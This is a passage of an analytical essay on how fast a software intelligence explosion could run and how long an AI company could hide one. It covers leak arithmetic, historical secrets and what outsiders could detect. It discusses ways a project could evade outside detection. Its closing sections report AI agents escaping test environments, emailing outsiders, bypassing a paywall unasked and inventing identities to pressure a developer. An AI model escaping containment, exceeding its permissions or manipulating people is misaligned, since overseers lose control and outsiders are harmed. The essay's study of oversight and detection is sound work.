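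The infinite sum is an idealisation in which efficiency becomes infinite in the 23rd month. Real efficiency has a limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only so many different programs and signals take time to cross them. If progress stopped at a 1,000-fold gain, the explosion with an r of 1.25 would last 17 months. More realistically, r would fall as researchers approached the limit, and the last few doublings would take longer than the formula gives.

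Nobody knows how far self-improvement could go. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. By those numbers, training could become about 100 times as efficient before it matched the brain, and they see no reason to think the brain is the limit. The model also doesn't show how many doublings separate an AI that matches human researchers from one far beyond them.

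The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. Eth and Davidson think the company's computers might run the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers soon after AI can do all the work, and they use a first doubling of one month as an illustration. Everything in the model then happens three times as fast. With an r of 1.25, the explosion takes less than eight months, and it would last two years only if r were about 1.07. Even with an r of 0.7, efficiency would grow about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare that with recent annual gains from better software and more computing power combined, but the 30-fold growth would start from systems that could already do AI research by themselves.

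### What value r might have

Researchers can estimate r from past progress by comparing how quickly research input and efficiency have grown. If cumulative research input doubles every twelve months and efficiency every eight, r is 1.5. The research group Epoch used the number of researchers in a field to represent research input. For programs that recognise images, its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

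Eth and Davidson first raised these figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because the measurements leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They then halved the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had a growing supply of chips throughout the years Epoch studied. Both adjustments were rough judgements. If the first doubling takes three months, the bottom of the final range gives an eightfold gain in 21 months, and the top gives a complete explosion in ten months. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, if the stock of chips stays fixed and people don't step in to prevent it.

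Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also writing for Forethought in 2025, asked how much progress such an explosion would produce. They ran many simulations, varying the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the value of r, and the distance to the ceiling. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. They expected a large burst of progress that would probably run out fairly early. Their percentages only cover progress within a year, and the whole explosion could last longer.

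AI Futures objects that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into more parallel workers. A researcher with excellent judgement is hard to replace with any number of mediocre ones, so AI Futures measures research taste directly. Lifland explained on AXRP that whether progress accelerates depends on two numbers. M is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that result from a tenfold increase in efficiency. Beta is the number of tenfold increases in cumulative research needed to raise efficiency tenfold. Progress accelerates when M is greater than beta. The simple model above fixes M at 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of workers, and r is then 1 divided by beta. Two forecasters who agree on how quickly ideas get harder to find could therefore disagree about whether there will be an explosion if they expect different values of M.

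### What could make it longer

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but AI research as a whole only five times as fast, since people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Lifland later said on the AXRP podcast that, in the newer model, even unlimited coding ability would make research only about 15 times as fast.

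*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes this limit further by modelling research output as the product of labour and computing power, with exponents of about one-third on labour and two-thirds on computing power. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers produces only 26% more research, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. This cuts the effective value of r to a third of its original value. When r is 2, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last instead of 29% less time. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3.

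Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a test needs half as much as before, the same chips can run twice as many. This bottleneck disappears if the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of AI researchers. But it returns if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, because those models would use up the computing power saved.

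So the dispute is mostly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests they can learn quite a lot. However, Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each past increase in computing power may have made new discoveries easy to find, and a project with a fixed stock of chips would not get another such increase. The paper containing the sceptical calculation proposes experiments that could help resolve this, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

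Training takes time too. If every new generation of AI needed a two-month training run, a project could complete only twelve generations in two years. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 25% less time, they would fit into eight months. But the project would have to use part of its progress to shorten the runs. For example, it could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model with ten times the computation in a third of the time.

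Davidson estimated that retraining would make reaching strongly superhuman AI take one to three times as long. The ten-month explosion with an r of 2 would then last between ten months and two and a half years. A two-year explosion might therefore come from weak returns with few delays, or from strong returns slowed by long training runs.

People could also slow progress. If 5% of a project's research time goes on tasks that only people can do, and they can't do them any faster, the whole project can go at most 20 times as fast, however fast the AI becomes. Eth and Davidson expect researchers whom AI has freed from other work to move to these tasks, which would then receive 20 times as much human effort. That would help with hard problems that more people could work on, but much less with tasks that involve waiting for a safety test or a manager's approval.

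Companies would also be under pressure to hand the remaining tasks to AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One, a professor, expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove humans from the process by any means. The 25 agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about explosive growth. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so this split may not hold across the field.

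The simple model also leaves out the delay from dividing research among many workers. Ten researchers working for a month usually achieve less than one researcher working for ten months, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Eth and Davidson think this would slow AI researchers less, since they can copy themselves and share everything they know. Any remaining inefficiency would make successive doublings closer in length, so an explosion would accelerate more slowly.

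### What could make it shorter

Better research taste could make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Lifland treats taste as a multiplier on computing power, so a project with five times better taste learns five times as much from each experiment. If there is a very fast explosion, he expects it to come mostly from better taste. There must be a limit to how much anyone can learn from one experiment, but nobody has measured how close the best human researchers are to it.

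Eth and Davidson suggest that a project with a huge amount of AI labour could also shift more effort to the tools and instructions around a model, which developers can improve without a large training run. It might even go back to designing AI by hand. For decades, methods that used more computing power have beaten methods that relied on human ingenuity, but computing power was growing much faster than the supply of researchers. In an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, research labour would be the input that grew quickly.

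Yudkowsky makes a more general argument about speed against extrapolating trends that human researchers produced. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He sees no reason why such minds should take as long as we do to produce the next generation of computer chips. This is persuasive for work that consists of thinking, but a two-month training run still takes two months however fast the AI thinks.

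The supply of chips would probably not stay fixed either. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. AI could design better chips, and it could help to manufacture more of them. The returns to chip research have been very high. Eth and Davidson estimate that between 2006 and 2022, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. But each round of improvement has to wait for new factories. Lifland thinks even a year might be enough for automated chip research and production to matter. In a takeoff of two or three years, they could keep progress going after the software gains had slowed.

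### What a fixed delay hides

Like yearly releases, a fixed delay in disclosure hides more when progress speeds up. If a company tells outsiders about each new system six months after it starts using it, the delay hides a fourfold gain when efficiency doubles every three months, and a 64-fold gain when it doubles every month. A 64-fold gain means that the company can get as much research from its chips as it could have got from 64 times as many running the old software, not that the system is 64 times as intelligent.

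In an accelerating explosion, the hidden gain grows even if the reporting delay stays the same. With an r of 1.25 and a first doubling that takes three months, the six-month delay hides a gain of about 4-fold in month 6, 9-fold in month 12 and 47-fold in month 18. To keep the hidden gain to 4-fold in month 18, the company would have to report within about seven weeks.

A delay of the same length also takes up a larger share of a shorter takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that OpenBrain's internal systems in *AI 2027* were often at least a few months ahead of what the public could see. A three-month lag would take up an eighth of a two-year explosion, but a third of the nine-month explosion in the scenario.

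## How long a company could keep it secret

A three-month lag can occur without anyone hiding anything, because testing a model and preparing it for sale can easily take that long. Hiding an intelligence explosion for most of two years would take deliberate effort. The company would have to give up some of the benefits of publicity, and everyone who knew would have to keep quiet.

### Reasons to hide an explosion

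Theft, public alarm, government intervention and faster rivals are all reasons to hide an intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo expects the leaders of such a project to act on fears like these. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), he compares them with the officials who ran the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its money.

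Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back a model that can do AI research. In 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, the most common reason, raised in twelve, was that selling such a model would help competitors. The shortage of chips came up in ten, since a chip that is answering customers can't run experiments. One researcher who used to work at a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, selling access would pay better only if customers paid more than ten times what the computing cost.

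A company can withhold a model for these commercial reasons while disclosing that it exists. Hiding its existence makes sense only if the company worries about what people would do once they knew.

Other researchers in the same interviews expected companies to keep releasing their best models. Money was again a common reason, cited in ten interviews. One startup founder said the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and do it by showing investors growing revenue. In seven interviews, researchers thought governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. One employee of a leading company argued that AI companies know far less about every other field than about AI, so they would gain more by trading with the rest of the economy than by trying to automate it alone.

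Publicity also helps with hiring, because talented people like to work on well-known products. Some kinds of AI might also have to learn from millions of conversations with customers. An intelligence explosion would weaken both reasons for openness, though a company would still have to pay for its chips. If its AI did most of the research, the company would need fewer recruits, and the AI might learn more from its own experiments than from customers.

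### Who would pay for it

The 2025 essay on secret intelligence explosions estimates that one would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as a reasonable middle range. These figures come from a simple extrapolation of training costs, so even the middle range is little more than a guess.

Private investors have funded projects of that size before. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost about $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025. But the tunnel's investors could read the plans and visit the site. Investors in a secret intelligence explosion would have to either trust the company or learn enough to become insiders themselves, which would add people who might leak the secret.

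The essay suggests some ways around this. The company could keep selling weaker models, which cost less to run and need less protection. It could also give a few very profitable firms, such as those that trade with mathematical models, limited access to a stronger model. Or it could enter those businesses itself.

People who replied to the essay doubted this would raise enough money. One pointed out that a slightly worse model is often cheap and good enough, which limits what customers will pay for the best one. He also thought investors were already nervous about whether any AI company could protect its profits from competitors. The author answered that competition hadn't stopped investors from putting enormous sums into AI. That is true, but those investors were investing in companies with famous products and fast-growing sales. Nobody has tested whether they would invest as much in a company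 that asked them to take its progress on trust.

The same critic also argued that if only one or two companies were rich enough to attempt an intelligence explosion, governments would know which ones to watch.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in any given year. Over t years, we should expect Npt leaks. If the leaks are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance that there are none is exp(−Npt).

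We assume p is 1%. With 30 insiders, we then expect 0.6 leaks in two years, and the chance of no leak is about 55%. With 300 insiders, we expect six leaks, and the chance of none is about 0.25%. The chance of keeping the secret falls to 50% after 28 months with 30 insiders, and after just under three months with 300. A company that wanted a 90% chance of keeping the secret for two years could have at most five insiders.

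The physicist David Robert Grimes developed a model of this kind to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three real secrets that insiders eventually exposed:

- the PRISM programme, in which the US National Security Agency collected people's internet data (up to 30,000 insiders, six years);
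- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available (up to 6,700 insiders, 25 years);
- the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests (up to 500 insiders, six years).

He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p. He found that p was about 0.0004% a year for the first two cases and 0.0245% a year for the FBI case.

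Grimes's formula differs slightly from the simple one above. He calculates the chance that at least one insider leaks within a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and treats it as the expected number of leaks per year. This makes little difference for small groups. With a p of 1%, 30 insiders have a 59% chance of two years' silence instead of 55%. But a probability can't be greater than 1, so his expected number of leaks can't exceed one a year. His formula would give 300 insiders a 15% chance of two years' silence, 60 times the simple formula's result. The simple formula seems more realistic for large groups, since several people can leak in the same year.

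Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, is a case closer to an AI company. Work began in spring 2017, and the news site The Intercept exposed the project in August 2018, when a few hundred employees knew about it. With 300 insiders, 16 months and Grimes's assumption of even odds, p is about 0.17%. One project is very weak evidence, but this estimate falls between Grimes's figures and the assumed 1%.

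The table uses the simple formula to show the chance that a secret lasts two years.

| Yearly chance that an insider exposes it | 30 insiders | 300 insiders | 3,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM, Tuskegee) | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 99% | 86% | 23% |
| 0.17% (Dragonfly) | 90% | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% (assumed) | 55% | 0.25% | Practically none |

So we can learn little from the model about a group of 300 until we know p. Grimes's values for p may not fit AI companies, for several reasons, some of which suggest a higher p and others a lower one.

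Grimes's estimates of p may be too high because, as he acknowledges, he used only secrets that came out. But he also probably counted far too many insiders, which lowers the estimates. In the PRISM case, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, p would be 30 times as high.

Someone who leaks from an intelligence agency may also go to prison, whereas a company employee who leaks is more likely to lose their job or be sued. AI researchers often move between companies and have friends at several of them. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders report that researchers at leading companies sometimes volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. They also get good gossip about one company from friends at another.

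Companies can also leak secrets by accident, without any insider deciding to reveal them. In March 2026, a default setting on Anthropic's website system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that they included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which the company described as its most capable model so far. Anthropic was already preparing to announce Mythos, though, and a company that planned to hide a model would have no reason to draft an announcement.

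The model also assumes that leaks are independent and that one is enough, but both assumptions could be wrong. A frightening test result might persuade ten employees to speak up in the same week, and people might not believe them. AI companies have made so many dramatic claims that people might mistake a researcher's post that the explosion had begun for advertising. People who discussed the 2025 essay thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the AI doing research by itself or many internal messages.

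### What changes when AI does the work

A company can reduce N if AI systems do most of the programming and run most of the experiments, because a small group of people could then direct the work of thousands of AI researchers. Unlike employees, those systems don't change jobs or spend time with people outside the company, and the company controls what they can see and remember. Kokotajlo expects only a few teams to know about the latest systems, along with the company's leaders and security staff. He thinks a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the systems could be trusted. That is close to the size of the group that would have a 55% chance of keeping the secret if p were 1%.

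Reducing N helps most if the company does it before there is anything to hide. When the size of the group changes, the risk in the simple formula depends on the total number of years that people spend as insiders. Suppose 300 people know in the first year and only 30 in the second. That makes 330 insider-years, and with a p of 1% the chance of two years' silence is still under 4%. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adapts his formula to changing groups and gives a chance of about 30%, because its expected number of leaks still never exceeds one a year. Both figures are too high if the 270 people no longer counted remember what they saw. Their knowledge goes out of date, but "the AI was already doing most of our research last spring" would be enough to alert a government.

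People outside the research teams may also have to know. Directors approve budgets, lawyers read contracts, and security staff look into anything odd. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House as well, because a president who is already involved would be less likely to side with a whistleblower. Each of these people adds to N, and officials who leave the government can take the secret with them.

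The AI systems themselves might also reveal the project. During testing, Mythos got out of the closed environment where Anthropic was running it. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, a researcher found out from an unexpected email sent by the model. An email to a colleague doesn't harm secrecy, but a model that can send one might also email people outside the company.

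### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the best-known large secret, stayed hidden for about three years. The Army created the organisation behind it in August 1942. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the secrecy ended on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Americans then learned that their government had built an industry with a payroll comparable to that of the country's car makers.

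The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to project records cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Because turnover was high, about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by the end of the war. The project cost about $2.2 billion in total.

Very few of these people knew what they were making. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* quotes a 1945 estimate from *Life* magazine that perhaps only a thousand knew the work involved atoms, so N was closer to 1,000 than to 125,000. But if p were 1%, even a thousand people would have had only about one chance in ten trillion of keeping the secret for three years. For them to have had an even chance, p would have to be 0.023%, almost the same as Grimes's estimate for the FBI.

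The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its figure from the project's official history, which counts the investigations of loose talk and other leaks from September 1943 onwards. If most of the leaks occurred in the last two years of the war, and the project employed about 100,000 people on average, there was roughly one leak a year for every 130 workers, or about 0.75%, which is close to the assumed 1%. But most of these leaks were careless remarks, and none gave the whole project away. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

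Leaks can therefore be common while exposure is rare, as long as nobody puts the pieces together. During the war, the government helped prevent that by asking newspapers not to print stories about atomic energy. The system was voluntary and sometimes failed, as when a Cleveland newspaper published an article about the secret laboratory at Los Alamos in March 1944. Most editors cooperated because the country was at war, and an AI company could not expect the same. In Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, Cynthia Kelly, founder of the Atomic Heritage Foundation, says that keeping such a project secret from Congress and the press would be impossible today. But an AI company wouldn't have to recruit half a million people, as the Manhattan Project did.

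Congressional leaders had learned of the Manhattan Project's importance, and the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* describes how they hid the money in larger spending bills. Other members could see that something enormous was going on. In February 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that members had heard rumours of great waste from their constituents and were growing impatient because they could not find out anything officially.

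The War Department had already turned away a Senate committee that wanted to visit the plutonium works in Washington State. Then Albert Engel, a congressman who helped oversee the Army's budget, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him that it had been indiscreet to dictate a letter about the project to a stenographer. He then advised his superiors to show Engel a rough list of what the project had spent on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy him for now. By then the project had run for two and a half years and spent $1.2 billion.

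So most of Congress knew that a huge secret project existed but not what it was for. During a two-year AI explosion, a legislator could likewise know that a company was spending tens of billions of dollars on chips but not what its best system could do.

### What the Soviet spies gained

The Soviet Union knew much more than Congress did. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, dates the first Soviet report of British and American plans for a bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its organisation to build one. In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov warned Stalin that Western scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

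Three of the spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the Army machinist David Greenglass, were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. Most of the project's spies volunteered because they believed in communism, and the United States has never identified some of them. In the summer of 1944, someone whom Soviet intelligence never identified left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York.

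The spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Two separate sources provided that design, which made Soviet scientists more confident that it wasn't a trick. On 29 August 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb almost identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier.

OSTI estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Without it, the American lead would have been 61 to 67 months instead of 49, so spying shortened the lead by about a fifth to a quarter. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb on its own by 1951 or 1952, which would mean spying saved two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved much time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they received, but he agrees that the material greatly reduced their uncertainty.

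The Soviet government had no wish to publish what it learned. A secret leaked to a foreign state can stay hidden from the public, unlike one leaked to a newspaper. The leak model therefore needs a separate p for each group that a company wants to hide from. A company might keep its project secret from legislators for two years, but from a determined intelligence service for less than two months.

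### How large the gap has been

AI companies already use models that the public hasn't seen, and the delay before release has varied. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. They put the delay at ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. The method behind o1, which insiders called Q*, existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released the model in September 2024.

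These two delays start at different stages of development. The seven months for GPT-4 start after its main training, and OpenAI spent about six of them on safety work and further improvement. The ten months for o1 start from an early version that was probably weaker than the one released to the public. Neither delay measures how long staff were using the finished product.

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after it first existed. Using a different measure, Buck and Anders estimate that a well-connected outsider would learn about as much from joining a leading AI company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees they asked gave similar answers. This estimate probably understates how far behind most people are, because the outsider they have in mind talks to researchers at these companies all the time.

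A company can announce a model long before releasing it to the public, so the two delays should be measured separately. Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after its staff began using the model. In April 2026 the company gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but declined to sell Mythos to the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. People outside that group learned about the model within about a month of its first use by staff, but the delay in getting access was much longer.

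By November 2026 the gap had become a public controversy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) was based on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. They also said some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

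From all this, outsiders can tell that the unreleased models exist, but not how many months ahead they are. Anthropic has published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by one of its unreleased models, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Two dozen people talked to Mills for a single article, which also suggests that leaks are common. Even if 5,000 people knew about these debates, that would be about one in 200 of them. But telling a reporter that colleagues are worried is easier than handing over proof of what a model can do.

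### Whether the gap will widen

Of the 20 AI researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer in 2025, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. One PhD student described a mixed outcome in which a company never releases its large model but uses it to train the cheaper models it sells. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the interviews into these categories, so the counts may not be exact.

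Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026) that the gap would grow even if nobody set out to deceive the public. As an intelligence explosion proceeds, the leading company has more to lose and less to gain from releasing a model.

Releasing a model takes up staff time and chips that a company could use to build the next one. Before a release, the company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but that don't help with AI research, such as designing slides. Voters may also demand a response if every release puts another group of office workers out of a job, whereas secret research attracts much less attention.

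The benefit of releasing a model shrinks when a company expects to reach superintelligence soon, because it may care little about a few more months of sales. Patel expects companies to stop releasing their best models if they are free to choose, so he wants a law that would tie a model's use in AI research to its public release.

Recent experience seems to contradict him. Buck and Anders observe that companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them, and they attribute this to competition. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because nobody else had anything like it. If a company waited that long in 2026, a competitor might already have released something better.

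But competition doesn't always favor release. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued in July 2026 that five or more companies might soon offer models of similar quality, which would drive down the price of access. A company with a narrow lead might then do better to keep its best model and use it to build products nobody else could match. Customers would see what those products could do, so the company would be withholding the model without hiding it. It would lose much of the revenue it earns from selling access, while investors were watching closely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea the same week and said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

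Anthropic has since sold shares on the Nasdaq exchange. A listed company must publish quarterly accounts and not mislead its shareholders, but it can keep most of its research results private. It could hide its best model's abilities much more easily than its spending on computing.

Patel is describing a company that is winning, and the pressure to release is strongest when no company is clearly winning. Buck and Anders make the same distinction, and expect the gap to shrink a little more in the near term, then widen if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it safely ahead. The quick releases of recent years came when no company had a long lead. In a local explosion, one company would have such a lead and could delay its releases.

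## What outsiders could notice

If the leading company delayed its releases, outsiders would have to judge its progress from evidence such as its buildings, its accounts and what its staff said. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that such evidence might not be enough. They think an intelligence explosion inside a company could let it accumulate power undetected, and that an explosion driven by software, which needs no new chips or buildings, might give outsiders no visible warning.

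The speed-up of AI research at Anthropic in 2026 is a partial test of this claim. Anthropic wasn't trying to hide it, and people still directed most of the research, so a secret explosion would probably be harder to see. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's records for the fullest account, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

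### Data centres and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide. Anyone can buy satellite images of the site and roughly estimate how much power it can use from the number of cooling units and the size of the electrical equipment. The power company and the local planning office usually know about the project before building starts, which may be a year or more before the chips are running.

Outsiders can sometimes check how much of that equipment is in use. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, published thermal images showing 33 gas turbines giving off heat at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The city's mayor had said that only 15 were running.

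Outsiders can estimate the number of chips at a site fairly well from its power use. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that uses 140 megawatts has about 100,000 chips. It's much harder to tell what the chips are doing. An AI agent doing research spends most of its time generating text and computer code, which is also how a chatbot answers a customer. Both jobs can use the same chips, racks and cooling, and they give off the same heat. The agents' experiments look like ordinary training runs, which AI companies carry out all the time.

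Internet traffic is a weak guide to whether a site is serving customers or running internal agents. Customers' questions come from outside, while internal agents can exchange messages within the building, but text takes up so little space that a site could serve a huge number of customers through a fairly small connection. A million copies of a model, each producing 50 word fragments a second at four bytes apiece, generate 1.6 gigabits of data per second, and one optical fibre can carry hundreds of times as much. Encryption would also stop an eavesdropper from reading the traffic. Power use may not distinguish the two either, because companies can keep it steady by running training at night, when customers ask less.

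A company could greatly expand its research without changing anything a satellite can see. Suppose it uses 20% of its chips for research and 80% for customers. If it moves half of the customers' chips to research, research gets 60%, three times its previous share, while the site's power use stays about the same. Customers might notice slower answers, stricter limits or higher prices, but they would probably blame a chip shortage, which has often been the cause in the past.

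Stix and colleagues are right about this kind of evidence. Satellite images can show which companies have enough chips for an intelligence explosion, but they can't show that one has started.

### Hidden data centres

A project that wanted more chips than outsiders knew about would have to build an undeclared data centre. Secret nuclear sites give some idea of how long it might stay hidden. An Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, a year or two after construction began. The United States, Britain and France revealed a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, in September 2009, two or three years after work started. Their intelligence agencies had already known about it for some time.

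Syria hid its reactor at Al Kibar for about six years. Construction began in about 2001, and Israel identified the reactor from photographs it obtained in 2007. American analysts had already noticed the building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for.

These three cases suggest that discovery takes between one and six years from the start of construction. Suppose a hidden data centre takes 18 months to build and a two-year explosion begins on the day it opens. If outsiders find the site one year after construction begins, they have six months to prepare. If they find it after two and a half years, the explosion is half over, and if they find it after six, the explosion ended two and a half years earlier.

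The comparison is rough, and it leaves out any site that nobody has found. A data centre with 100,000 chips might be easier to find than a small reactor, because it uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes and only a few companies can supply the chips. But it also looks like hundreds of legitimate data centres, while few buildings look like a reactor. A thousand chips would need only as much power as a large office building, so satellites would be little help in finding a small project like the one Byrnes imagines.

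Hidden data centres are mainly a worry for governments that have signed an agreement to limit AI, or that are watching a rival country. A leading AI company could run an intelligence explosion in the enormous data centres it is already known to have.

### Accounts and fundraising

A listed company's accounts could reveal that it had moved chips from serving customers to research, which satellite images would not show. The accounts list these two costs separately, so the move should alter both figures. If research spending rose sharply while sales stayed flat, analysts would ask why.

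Outsiders would be asking questions some months late. A large American company has 40 days after a quarter ends to file its quarterly accounts. If it moved the chips in the first week of January, the public might not see the change until about 10 May, when more than a sixth of a two-year explosion would be over. The company also has some freedom in how it divides shared costs, and a large but ordinary training run would affect the figures in much the same way.

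Private companies publish no such accounts, although their investors and lenders see some of the numbers. Fundraising gives an earlier sign, because a company has to raise money before spending it. But every leading AI company is raising enormous sums and telling investors that it expects rapid progress, so one that had begun an intelligence explosion might not look unusual.

### Staff who speak out

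Employees know what the chips are doing and can tell outsiders within hours, but how long it takes before anyone does varies widely. Stix and colleagues mention an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The article appeared in 2023, when the information no longer made much difference.

In November 2026, the news site Axios reported what more than two dozen people had told it about unreleased models, and this news may have reached the public much sooner. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If the people who spoke to Axios meant the newest of these, the public heard about their worries within a month or two of the end of its training.

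Outsiders can learn from such reports that something important is happening, but it's hard to judge how important. An anonymous employee who calls a model "far more powerful" might mean that it is a few months or a few years ahead of the public ones. Employees may also exaggerate because they're frightened, want their side to win an internal argument, or own shares. Two dozen people who agree are more convincing than one, but they may all have heard the story from the same colleague.

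A lack of publications can also be a sign, as the missing papers on fission were for Flerov. It would be a poor sign for AI companies, which already publish little about their methods. An outsider might learn more if a company suddenly stopped hiring researchers, although a company short of money would do the same.

### Results that need an unreleased model

Some results are so far beyond what released models can do that outsiders can infer that a better model exists. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with an unreleased version of Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's maintainers confirmed the next day that it was correct, so outsiders didn't have to rely on Anthropic's claim.

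The check covered the mathematics, not how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Outsiders had to rely on Alpöge to know how much guidance the model needed, and on Anthropic to know how much computing power it used. A model that excels at proving theorems may be less good at choosing AI experiments, because a computer can check a proof at once, while an experiment may take weeks and have an unclear result.

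The public learned all this when Anthropic chose to publish it. A company that wanted to hide its best model could have kept the proof secret, or published it without saying how it was found. Results that the company needed to sell would be harder to hide. For example, if a company used secret models to make its products much cheaper to run and then cut its prices, competitors would wonder how it could afford to. The company might have found a better algorithm, or it might be selling at a loss to win customers, as technology companies often do.

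### Accidents that reach other people's systems

A company can't choose when an accident happens. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later published a short investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its president, Chris Painter, testified before the US Senate in September.

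Anthropic has had accidents as well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report that Claude, without being asked, got around a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, another Claude model invented identities to pressure a real software developer.

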